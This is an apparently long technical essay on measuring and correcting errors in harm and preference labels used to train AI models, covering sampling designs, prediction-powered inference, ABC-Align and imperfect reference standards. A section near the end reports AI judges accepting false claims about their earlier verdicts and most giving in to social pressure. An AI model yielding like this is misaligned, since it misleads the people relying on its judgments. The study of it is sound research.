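Suppose a dataset has 100,000 texts, and re-checking a simple random sample of 1,000 changes 60 labels. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 4.6% to 7.7%, so between 4,600 and 7,700 labels in the dataset are probably wrong. The percentage interval would be practically the same for a dataset of ten million. Re-checking the sample measures the error rate but hardly improves the data, since correcting the 60 labels leaves about 5,940 wrong ones.

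Re-checking a random sample can show that errors are rare, but not that a large dataset has none. If re-checking 300 random labels changes none of them, the error rate may still be about 1%, because at that rate all 300 would be correct 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels with no changes. If only one of the 100,000 labels is wrong, the developer has to re-check 95,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

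### What the error rate alone implies

Suppose raters labelled 30% of the texts harmful, and the developer knows only that at most 7.7% of the labels are wrong. The true share of harmful texts could be as low as 22.3% (30 − 7.7) if all the wrong labels are false alarms, or as high as 37.7% (30 + 7.7) if they are all missed harms. The economists Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, proved that no narrower range is justified without further assumptions. They published the approach in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). They think that when the data only limit a quantity to a range, it is more natural to report the range than to pick a number inside it.

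Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, and *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) develops a general way to use them. For example, if neither misclassification rate exceeds 7.7%, the true share must lie between 24.2% and 32.5%. But a limit on the overall error rate does not justify this assumption. If 37.5% of the texts were harmful and raters missed a fifth of those but mislabeled no harmless texts, they would label 30% of the texts harmful and only 7.5% of the labels would be wrong.

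These ranges can be very wide when the thing being measured is rare. *Skip sequencing* (Manski and Molinari, 2008) discusses a survey of older people in which 7.3% reported needing help with bathing or showering. Nobody had checked these answers, so the paper uses a limit on errors drawn from other studies. Repeat interviews in one study suggested that at most 17% of such answers were wrong, while a comparison with nurses' reports in another suggested up to 36%. With a limit of 25%, the true share could be between 0 and 32.3%. If the 25% limit applies separately to people who need help and people who don't, the upper end falls to 9.7%. The lower end stays at zero because the limit on errors is larger than the reported share, so every "yes" could be a mistake.

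### Using the direction of the errors

A developer who has re-checked a sample knows more than the number of changed labels. Suppose the 1,000 re-checked texts look like this.

| | Reference label harmful | Reference label harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First label harmful | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| First label harmless | 15 | 685 | 700 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 60 changes, 45 removed a harm label and 15 added one. The first labels therefore overstate the share of harmful texts by 3 percentage points, and the corrected share is 27%. The 95% interval is about 25.5% to 28.5%, which is 3 points wide, compared with 15.4 points for the range based on the number of errors alone.

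Sometimes a developer can carry over the error rates from a check but not the corrected share, for instance when the same raters label a new dataset with a different mix of texts. In the table, raters missed 15 of 270 harmful texts, so b is 5.6% and probably below 9.0%. They raised 45 false alarms on 730 harmless texts, so a is 6.2% and probably below 8.2%. With these upper limits, the formula in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* gives

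(observed share − a) / (1 − a) ≤ true share ≤ observed share / (1 − b).

If raters also label 30% of the new dataset harmful, the true share of harmful texts lies between 23.7% and 33.0%, assuming the raters do no worse on the new texts than on the old ones.

The same paper shows that checking one group of items can be useful by itself. Suppose three language models all label the same 20% of texts harmful, and a re-check finds that they are right about at least 90% of those texts. Then at least 18% of all texts are harmful, however often the models are wrong about the rest. It also matters which models agree, not only how many. In an application to toxic language, using separate accuracy limits for each of three models gave a range about half as wide as counting their votes did.

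### Finding rare harms

A simple random sample works badly when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and raters miss 200 of those and wrongly flag 1,980 harmless ones. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about ten harmful ones. If raters missed two of the ten, the 95% interval for b would run from 3% to 56%. Knowing the overall error rate doesn't help much either. Even if the developer knew that exactly 2.18% of the labels were wrong, the true share of harmful messages could be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.0%.

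The developer can solve this by dividing the messages into groups, called strata, and sampling some groups more heavily than others. The first label is an obvious way to divide them. Suppose the developer re-checks 500 of the 2,780 messages with a harm label and 500 of the 97,220 without one. Each re-checked message then represents 5.56 messages in the first group and 194.4 in the second. If 144 of the first 500 and one of the second 500 turn out to be harmful, the estimated total of harmful messages is 144 × 5.56 + 1 × 194.4, or about 995.

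Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that one message, since finding none or two would change the estimate by 194. A second signal, such as a classifier's risk score, can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose the classifier gives a high score to 2,000 of the messages without a harm label, and these contain 150 of the 200 missed harms. The developer could then re-check 300 messages with a harm label, 200 with a high score but no harm label, and 500 of the rest. The table compares the three designs, each with 1,000 reference labels. The margins are 1.96 standard errors.

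| Design | Harmful messages in the sample | Margin for the 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, reference labels only | 10 | ±0.62 points |
| Two strata, by first label | 145 | ±0.40 points |
| Three strata, by first label and score | 102 | ±0.25 points |

The third design finds fewer harmful messages than the second, but it has the smallest margin because it samples more heavily where missed harms are likely.

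These margins describe each design's average performance, but a single sample can be misleading. In the third design, the 500 messages from the last group will contain no harmful message about three quarters of the time. The usual formula would then give an estimate of zero harmful messages in the group, with a margin of zero. But such a sample only shows that probably no more than 0.6% of the group, or 570 messages, is harmful. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 95 messages, the developer would need about 3,000 reference labels from this group alone. Measuring missed harms therefore takes many more reference labels than measuring false alarms.

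### A correction that works however bad the cheap labels are

The corrected share of 27% is an example of a general method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap labels, usually predictions from a model, with a few reference labels:

estimate = average cheap label in the large dataset − average of (cheap label − reference label) in the subsample.

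In the example this is 30% − 3%. The method does not need to know why the cheap labels are wrong, because the subsample directly measures how far they are off on average. With n reference labels and N cheap ones, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √( variance of the differences / n + variance of the cheap labels / N ).

For n = 1,000 and N = 100,000, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. With the reference labels alone, it would be 2.8 points, and matching the smaller margin would take more than 3,000 reference labels.

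Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow each item to have its own chance of selection, so their method also covers stratified samples. They call it design-based supervised learning. A model first predicts each item's reference label from the cheap label and other information. The developer then adds a weighted correction:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (reference label − prediction).

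Here π is the item's chance of selection, and R is 1 if the developer selected it and 0 otherwise. R equals 1 with probability π, so R / π is 1 on average. The average corrected value is therefore

prediction + (reference label − prediction) = reference label,

and the prediction cancels out, however bad it was. Suppose raters labelled a harmful message harmless, the model predicts 0 for it, and its chance of selection is 1 in 194. Its corrected value is 0 if the developer doesn't select it and 194 if the developer does, which averages to 1. Better predictions make such large corrections rarer and so narrow the interval, but the estimate would be right on average without them.

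The proof relies on knowing π, the chance of getting a reference label, for every item. If reviewers skip some of the selected texts because they find them upsetting or hard to read, the real chances differ from the planned ones and the guarantee fails. It also fails if an item has no chance of selection, because no reference label could ever correct that item's prediction.

Another mistake is to train the prediction model on the same reference labels that later correct it. The model will fit those items unusually well, so its errors will look too small. Setting aside some reference labels for training avoids this but leaves fewer for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead divide the reference labels into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each on nine of the parts. Each model's errors are then measured on the part it has not seen, so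 every reference label is used for both training and correction. When they estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015 from satellite images and a few hundred field visits, their method gave narrower confidence intervals than setting labels aside.

Egami and colleagues simulated a regression on cheap, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested their method on 18 real datasets. In 17 of them, the task was to estimate how common each category was from a language model's labels and a set of reference labels, which numbered 100 in the results below. Typical error in these results means root mean squared error, in percentage points.

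| | Misinformation | Toxicity | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's labels | 77.6% | 56.6% | 35.9% |
| Intervals containing the truth, model's labels only | 0.6% | 0.0% | 17.4% |
| Intervals containing the truth, corrected | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Typical error, reference labels only | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Typical error, corrected | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The correction made the intervals trustworthy in all three cases, which protects a developer against bad labels. But for toxicity and hate speech, the model's labels were so poor that the estimates were hardly better than those from the 100 reference labels alone.

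The correction also applies only to averages and other summaries of a dataset. Egami and colleagues point out that it doesn't help someone who needs the right label for each document. Afterward, the developer knows that about 27% of the texts are harmful, but all the wrong labels outside the subsample remain.

### How many reference labels to buy, and for which items

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for choosing the size of the subsample. Its rule of thumb is that using the cheap labels well reduces the number of reference labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the cheap and reference labels. For yes-or-no labels, this correlation can be calculated from the two misclassification rates and the share of harmful items.

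In the example with 27% harmful texts, the squared correlation is 0.73, so estimating the share to within one percentage point takes about 2,000 reference labels instead of 7,600. When only 1% of messages are harmful, the raters' labels are right 97.8% of the time, but the squared correlation is 0.22. Estimating that share to within 0.2 percentage points still takes about 7,400 reference labels instead of 9,500. So when harm is rare, highly accurate rater labels don't necessarily reduce the number of reference labels needed by much.

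To get these savings, the developer must refine the basic method by multiplying the cheap labels by a factor before adding the correction. For the rare harms, the best factor is about 0.29. With a factor of 1, the developer would need about 20,600 reference labels, more than twice as many as with no cheap labels at all, because the raters' false alarms add more noise than their correct flags remove.

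The rule of thumb assumes that every item has the same chance of a re-check. A developer can do better by varying the chances, as the stratified designs did. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method for setting them automatically. An earlier rule made an item's chance of selection proportional to the prediction model's uncertainty about it, but uncertainty scores are often unreliable. OPAL instead fits a smooth curve that converts the score into a chance of selection, choosing the curve that gives the narrowest interval for the quantity of interest within a fixed budget.

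The best chance of a re-check for each message depends on the quantity being estimated. Suppose 10% of messages are in a certain dialect, and a developer wants to compare the rate of harmful messages in that dialect with the rate in other messages. If harm is equally common and equally hard to predict in both groups, Ma and Candès's variance formula implies that a message in the dialect should have nine times the chance of a re-check that another message has, which splits the re-checks evenly between the groups. If the developer wants to estimate only the overall share of harmful messages, messages in both groups should have the same chance.

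The paper's main example is a similar comparison, of how common enlarged hearts are in patients above and below 40. A model labels the chest X-rays, and the developer can afford expert labels for 10 to 20% of them. In the best cases, OPAL's estimates were as precise as estimates made without the model from nearly three times as many expert labels on randomly chosen X-rays. For harm labels, the gain would depend on whether the uncertainty scores show where the mistakes are. Messages that a model confidently mislabels as harmless would rarely be selected, and each one selected would have to represent many others in the estimate.

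### From an average to the weights of a reward

The same kind of sample can also measure errors in preference labels. If 60 of 1,000 labels change when re-checked, the flip rate is again between about 4.6% and 7.7%. The developer can use these values in the corrected loss described earlier. Suppose 80% of labels favour one kind of answer over another, a reward gap of 1.39. If all pairs have the same flip rate, the true gap is between 1.59 and 1.77.

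That condition may fail, and we can't tell from an average error rate whether it does. If 5% of the comparisons concern medicine doses, all of those labels could be wrong while the overall rate stayed below 7.7%. The learned reward would then favour the wrong answer to every question about doses.

A limit on the error in a reward's parameters is more informative. If the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to such regressions. In outline, they measure how much errors in the original labels bias each weight, then keep only the weights that are compatible with the data after correcting for that bias.

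Suppose the reward depends only on which answer is longer, and 62% of the cheap labels favour the longer one, which gives length a weight of 0.49. In a re-check of 1,000 pairs, 45 labels change from the longer answer to the shorter one and 15 change the other way. This lowers the share to 59% (interval about 57.5% to 60.5%) and the weight to 0.36 (interval 0.30 to 0.43). The re-check has removed a systematic error without assuming that all pairs have the same flip rate.

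This works for a modest number of parameters. Zrnic and Candès assume that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, and they leave problems with very many parameters to future work. A neural reward model can have billions of parameters, and very different settings can produce the same scores, so an interval for any one parameter would mean little. Researchers have therefore tried to build the correction into training itself.

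### ABC-Align

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, consider a developer who has a few preference labels from people and many from another model, called the teacher. Each step of training follows a gradient, which tells how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss. An existing method, PP-SSL, corrects the gradient in the same way as prediction-powered inference corrects an average:

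human gradient on the small set + λ × (teacher gradient on the large set − teacher gradient on the small set).

The term in brackets is zero on average, so the teacher's mistakes do not bias the result. But even with unlimited teacher labels, some noise from the small set of human labels usually remains. Frankel and colleagues also cite a proof that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of reference labels needed by more than half.

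ABC-Align accepts some bias in return for less noise. Its gradient is

a × human gradient + b × teacher gradient on the large set + (1 − a − b) × teacher gradient on the small set.

If a is 1, the gradient is unbiased. For smaller values, a fraction 1 − a of the teacher's bias remains. With unlimited teacher labels, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S / n),

where B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of human labels in each step, and S is the noise in one human label's gradient that the teacher's label cannot explain. If B² equals S / n, then a is one half, and the mean squared error of the gradient is half that of the best unbiased method. With ten times as many human labels, a rises to 0.91. B and S are unknown, so the method adjusts a and b during training, using the human labels to gauge how far the teacher is off.

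In the first large test, Frankel and colleagues used 80,000 comparisons and trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They simulated a teacher by randomly flipping some of the human labels. With human labels on 1% of the pairs and a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time, the reward model ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone. ABC-Align reached only about 68% in a separate comparison of settings, even with five times as many human labels and half as many flips. The training set-ups probably differed, so only figures from the same experiment are comparable.

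Random flips are also a mild test. Frankel and colleagues describe a teacher who flips labels at random as unbiased, but Wu found by swapping labels that random flips can shrink the gaps in a learned reward a good deal while barely changing accuracy. A method that tolerates bias therefore looks better on accuracy than it might if the size of the gaps counted.

A second test used other models as teachers, with human labels on 5% of the pairs. The table shows the share of held-out pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. "Pooled" means human and teacher labels were mixed without correction.

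| Teacher | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Model with a random scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The teacher in the last row agreed with people no more often than chance, yet ABC-Align did five points better with it than training on the human labels alone. The method also did better with the second-best teacher than with the best. Some of the gain may therefore come from a side effect, such as steadier training steps, rather than from information from the teacher about people's preferences.

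ABC-Align also performed best when Frankel and colleagues trained a chat model directly with DPO. With human labels on 5% of the pairs, the model ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 68% for a model trained without a teacher on human labels for 30% of the pairs. On school mathematics, ABC-Align beat PP-SSL by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, but the trusted signal there was whether the answer was correct, so that result is only weak evidence about judgments of value. None of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters.

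Because ABC-Align accepts bias, it lacks the main attraction of the earlier methods, an interval that holds however bad the cheap labels are. Its guarantees cover the error in the gradient and how close training comes to a point where the loss stops falling, but they do not limit how wrong the reward can be for a particular answer.

### From a reward to what a chat model does

A limit on average error, or on a gradient, is not much of a guide to how a chat model trained against the reward will behave. In the earlier example with 10,000 possible answers, training raised the probability of a single overrated harmful answer to 69%. If the developer had re-checked 1,000 random answers from the starting model, it would have had a 90% chance of missing that answer.

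If training makes no answer more than C times as likely as before, the average size of the reward's error on the new answers is at most C times its average size on the old ones. In the example, the average error starts at 0.001 points and training makes the harmful answer about 6,900 times as likely, so the limit is 6.9 points, which is also the actual average. With a C of 2, the average error could at most double, but the chat model would learn much less from the reward. C depends on the answer whose probability grows by the largest factor, and a developer can't find that answer by looking at a few samples.

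Re-checking the trained model's own answers is easier. The developer draws prompts at random from those that people are likely to send, has the model answer them, and gets reference labels for the answers. If none of 300 answers is harmful, the model probably gives harmful answers to no more than about 1% of such prompts. This limit doesn't depend on assumptions about the reward model or the labels used to train it. But it applies only to that version of the model and that mix of prompts, so the developer has to draw a new sample whenever either changes.

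## What if the people who re-check can also be wrong?

The corrections in the last section assume that the reference labels are right. Epidemiologists who study diet also rely on a reference that can be wrong. They ask thousands of people to fill in a questionnaire about what they usually eat, then ask some of them to keep a detailed food record as the reference. But people who under-report on the questionnaire may also under-report in the record. *Measurement error adjustment in essential fatty acid intake* explains that such shared biases make the questionnaire look more accurate than it is.

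Medical researchers call a trusted reference method a gold standard. In 1993 Sholom Wacholder and colleagues called an imperfect one an "alloyed gold standard". Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997), in *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"*, proved that a common correction remains unbiased with an alloyed reference if the reference's errors are uncorrelated with those of the method being corrected. With a third method whose errors are unrelated to those of the other two, researchers can also estimate how strongly the errors of those two are correlated. In data on exercise and diet, Spiegelman and colleagues found that these correlations tended to be small and that allowing for them changed the results little.

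This is less reassuring for yes-or-no labels. If a text is harmful, neither a rater nor a reviewer can err by calling it too harmful, so their errors lean the same way even if they make mistakes independently. With a and b for the raters' misclassification rates, a′ and b′ for the reviewers', and p for the share of harmful texts, the covariance between the two errors is

p(1 − p)(a + b)(a′ + b′),

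which is above zero unless one of the two groups never errs or all the texts are of one kind.

### A correction that makes things worse

In the earlier re-check of 1,000 texts, the reviewers lowered the estimated share of harmful texts from 30% to 27%. Suppose that 40 of the 685 texts that raters and reviewers both called harmless contain coded slurs that neither group recognised. The true share is then 31%, so the correction moved the estimate further from the truth, and the 95% interval of 25.5% to 28.5% excludes the true value. The re-check also understates the raters' errors. They seem to miss 5.6% of harmful texts but really miss 55 of 310, or 18%.

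Independent mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, raters miss 20% of those and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, and reviewers independently mislabel 1% of each kind. The reviewers will call 1.98% of messages harmful, almost twice the true share, and half of those will be harmless. Measured against these reference labels, the raters seem to miss 59% of harmful messages instead of 20%. *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy using a "fuzzy gold standard"* (Phelps and Hutson, 1995) reports both effects in simulations of medical tests.

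Reviewers who cannot see the first label can still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, distinguishes between whether a reference is independent, whether it is accurate, and whether it represents the disease or only a shadow on an image. A dentist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray provides an independent reference, but not a fully accurate one, because such scans detect only about 90% of the disease that tissue samples confirm. Reviewers of harm labels can likewise work independently and carefully and still apply a poor definition of harm.

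When a laboratory test is compared with an imperfect reference, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the term "agreement", because terms such as "sensitivity" suggest that the truth is known. A developer could similarly report that reviewers agreed with 85% of the harm labels, without claiming that the other 15% were wrong.

### Three layers of labels

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the correction to cases where the first re-check is unreliable. A machine scores every item. Two human raters also label a random sample, and an adjudicator, such as an expert, adds a third label to a random part of that sample. The researcher chooses the probability of selection at each stage, which must be above zero for every item.

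The method applies the earlier correction twice. One model predicts the adjudicator's label from the machine score, the two raters' labels and other features of the item. The adjudicated labels correct that prediction. The result then corrects a second prediction, which uses the machine score and the other features but no human labels:

audited value = first prediction + (V / ρ) × (adjudicated label − first prediction),

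final value = second prediction + (R / π) × (audited value − second prediction).

Here π is the chance that an item goes to the raters, and ρ is the chance that it then goes to the adjudicator. R is 1 if the item goes to the raters, and V is 1 if it then goes to the adjudicator. Each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose a comment has a 10% chance (π) of going to the raters and, if it does, a 25% chance (ρ) of then going to the adjudicator, who would label it an attack. The model gives the comment a 20% chance of being an attack without the raters' labels and a 90% chance with them. The comment counts as 0.2 if nobody looks at it, 7.2 if only the raters do, and 11.2 if the adjudicator does too. These outcomes have probabilities of 90%, 7.5% and 2.5%, so the average is 0.18 + 0.54 + 0.28 = 1, which matches the adjudicator's label (1 for an attack). The average would still match if the raters were biased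 or shared their mistakes, because the calculation uses their labels only to predict the adjudicator's.

An expert who saw only disputed items would miss the 40 coded slurs, since everyone agreed that those texts were harmless. Chew and Williams recommend adjudicating disputed items more often but also including some that the raters agree on.

### What happened without an adjudicator

Chew and Williams first tested the method on simulated data, running each of three scenarios 1,000 times with 50,000 items per run. They estimated how strongly a feature of the items predicts the true label, measured as a slope with a true value of 1. Estimates from machine scores, from single raters and from majority votes were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. Using the majority votes as reference labels in the standard correction did not help. The methods that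 used adjudicated labels had almost no bias, and their intervals contained the true value 94 to 96% of the time.

The new method's typical error was 17% lower than with adjudicated labels alone in the easiest scenario and 10% lower in the middle one. It barely helped in the hardest, where the raters' labels barely predicted the adjudicator's decisions. When a model's predictions of the adjudicator's verdicts replaced the adjudicator, the estimates were close to the truth on average, but their intervals were far too narrow and contained the true value only 65%, 26% and 7% of the time in the three scenarios.

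Someone checking only the overall share of positive items could easily have missed the raters' errors. On average, the human labels put that share within one percentage point of the true 42.6%, because false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out. But the errors still made the feature look much less important than it was.

Chew and Williams attribute the failure of majority voting to difficult items. Some items mislead most raters, and voting does not remove a mistake that the voters share. If a quarter of the items are hard, and raters are right about every easy item but only 20% of the time about hard ones, a single rater is right 80% of the time. A majority of eleven is right only 75% of the time, because it gets nearly every hard item wrong. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every item, the majority would be right almost 99% of the time.

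However, the experiment is a weak test of voting in general, because it used only two raters and broke ties at random. A vote of this kind cannot beat a single rater of average accuracy. For example, if each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of items and they disagree on 32%. A coin toss settles half of the disagreements correctly, which brings the total back to 80%.

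### The same labels against three targets

The second test used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers had judged whether each comment contained a personal attack, and Chew and Williams estimated how much less likely personal attacks are when the writer is logged in. Nobody knows the true labels, so they set aside a panel of crowdworkers and used the Dawid-Skene model to infer one true label per comment from the panel's judgments. Other crowdworkers served as the ordinary raters.

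Against this target, machine scores, single raters and majority votes were off by 0.33 to 0.39, and again none of their intervals contained the target. The three-layer method was off by 0.009, and 97.5% of its intervals contained the target. But Chew and Williams repeated the test with two other targets. The table shows the slopes their results imply.

| Target | Slope for the target | Single raters | Majority of two | Three-layer method |
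|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred true label | −1.42 | −1.09 | −1.09 | −1.41 |
| Majority vote of the panel | −1.50 | −1.09 | −1.08 | −1.51 |
| Share of the panel that saw an attack | −1.10 | −1.09 | −1.08 | −1.09 |

The raters' estimates are nearly the same in every row, but the target changes. If every comment has one true label, being logged in cuts the odds of an attack to about 24%, and the raters' figure of 34% is wrong. If the target is the share of people who see an attack, 34% is almost exactly right, and at least 98% of the raters' intervals contained the target. The raters' labels accurately described how opinion was divided, and an adjudicator would have "corrected" them only because the researcher had decided that each comment must be either an attack or not.

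### A biased adjudicator

For subjective labels, Chew and Williams define the truth as the label that the adjudication protocol would assign. Their method cannot test the separate assumption that this protocol measures what a researcher cares about.

Another simulation used an adjudicator who was wrong on 7.5% of items with a high value of the feature under study and 2.5% of the rest, or 5% on average. The estimated slope was about 0.13 too low, and the intervals contained the true value 78% of the time instead of 94%. A larger dataset would lower that percentage further. With four times as much data, the intervals would be half as wide but still centred on the wrong value, so fewer than half of them would contain the true one.

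### Where can the checking stop?

A developer could check the adjudicator by adding a fourth layer of labels, but then someone would have to check that layer too. At some point the developer has to accept a label without a further check.

One way to end the re-checking is to give somebody the last word. The American judge Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court is infallible only because it is final. OpenAI does something similar with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts, each with a short rubric for grading answers. To validate the rubrics, people labelled sample answers as compliant or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the rubrics' verdicts. Where the two differed, human reviewers decided whether the rubric, the grading model's reading of it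 or the human label was wrong.

OpenAI's staff are well placed to know what OpenAI meant, so stopping with their judgment is sensible if that is the target, but poor if the target is what is actually harmful. As with CourtGuard, the review also covered only mismatches, so it would have missed shared mistakes.

A panel of experts may have knowledge as well as authority, but its members may not agree. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two people, one of them a PhD student in psychology, rated how chatbots turn down requests. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 on whether an answer refused the request, but only 0.20 on how well it was grounded in psychology, the question that calls for expertise.

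Researchers can raise a panel's agreement by removing dissenters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded the one who agreed least with the others. Agreement among the remaining five was still only 0.47 on a chance-corrected scale, mostly because some saw a tie where others saw a winner. The excluded person may have been careless or may have noticed something the others missed.

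Discussion could help when reviewers make different mistakes, because one of them can point out a slur the others missed, but it can't help if none of them knows the slur. Their agreement after talking is also not independent evidence that they are right. Wu suggests that raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose, but did not test this.

Discussion of the rules themselves also tends to leave someone else in charge. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for Anthropic's models. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, while another was that it should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out many of the conflicts, but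 some remained.

The last candidate, the rater's own later endorsement, suits a developer who wants to record what raters think, but it is easy to distort. Most participants in Wu's experiment did not object when a page showed them the wrong answer as their own choice. Wu also cites research in which people whose choice between two faces had been secretly reversed carried the reversed preference into later choices. Secretly reversing people's answers about politics also shifted how they intended to vote. Showing raters a wrongly recorded label may therefore create the preference they are supposed to confirm.

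### Can a written rule have the last word?

A written rule seems to avoid these problems because anyone can read it and check a label against it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how far Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agree when they judge answers against the Model Spec. They generated more than 410,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Each judge received the complete document and decided whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it.

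Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Pairs of models agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked examples and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the text, not from oversight. In one example, a parent wants a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories violates the rule on factual accuracy.

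The rule for combining judges' verdicts can matter more than any single verdict. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models' answers failed 9.7% of the time when failure required a majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

The requests were meant to be difficult, so these results probably understate how well the Model Spec works in ordinary use, but the hard cases are the ones that reach an adjudicator. The judges were models, and human judges might agree more or less often about how to interpret the document.

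Judges agree less when the rules are vaguer. He et al. turned principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 56 rules, such as "be ethical and moral", and had five open-weight models judge real conversations against each rule separately. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a strict standard, and five judges would miss it half the time if each independently departed from a common answer in 13% of cases. But for two rules, the judges were split in more than 85% of the conversations. One of these rules requires "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

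Courts have ways to limit such disputes. They follow precedent, rank some laws above others, strike down rules that are too vague, and use conventions for reading a text narrowly or broadly. He et al. borrowed these reading conventions and told all the judges to read a rule in the same way. This usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, but which instructions helped varied from rule to rule. In some conversations, the same judge reached opposite verdicts when told to read a rule narrowly and when told to read it broadly, so someone still has to choose which reading the judges should share.

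Checkers agree more when the questions are narrower. For *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), three human experts and an AI evaluator checked answers against about 20 individual requirements each, and the kappa between human and AI verdicts was 0.86. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether answers showed one specific kind of violation and agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

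People do not always follow a clear rule, either. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave four annotators a full written definition of each type of harm. In one case involving piracy, the majority was wrong under the definition. Three annotators did not flag a conversation that it covered, apparently because they did not think of piracy as a real crime. In another case, the researchers could not tell what their own rule required. Their definitions treat a question about how people pirate software as a request for information, but they considered it ambiguous whether a question about how people smoke methamphetamine should be treated the same way.

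### AI judges under pressure

Wu also tested AI judges as possible replacements for human raters. Fifteen models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other answer and asked them to explain why it was better. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Most of the models were much harder to mislead than the human participants, but unlike the people, they could still see their earlier replies.

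To see how much the earlier reply mattered, Wu had the models first state their choice without giving reasons. Acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim. These results suggest that the weakness depends a good deal on the model, though the paper's summary mentions only the large increase.

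Nearly all of the models gave in to social pressure. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to change its mind, the median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable results. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are well behind the best current ones, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Still, the experiment suggests that AI judges, like human raters, should re-check an item without seeing the existing label.

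### AI models as re-checkers

On narrow questions, AI judges can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* matched individual people's labels 86.7% of the time, only slightly less often than people matched each other. Such comparisons can mislead when researchers first combine the human ratings into one label. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, an AI judge reached a kappa of 0.78 against the combined labels, while the five people who gave the ratings reached only 0.31 with each other. Only 9 of the 73 answers counted as flattering, so the judge's true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.

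Average agreement also doesn't show the direction of the mistakes. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges and several people decided whether answers respected a documented cultural norm. Each judge agreed with people about 86% of the time, but when they disagreed, the judge was stricter in about 86% of cases. People accepted 59% of the answers and the judges about 49%. A developer who used 10,000 labels from either judge as a reference would estimate an acceptance rate near 49%, with a margin of error of one percentage point, and checking it against the other judge would seem to confirm it.

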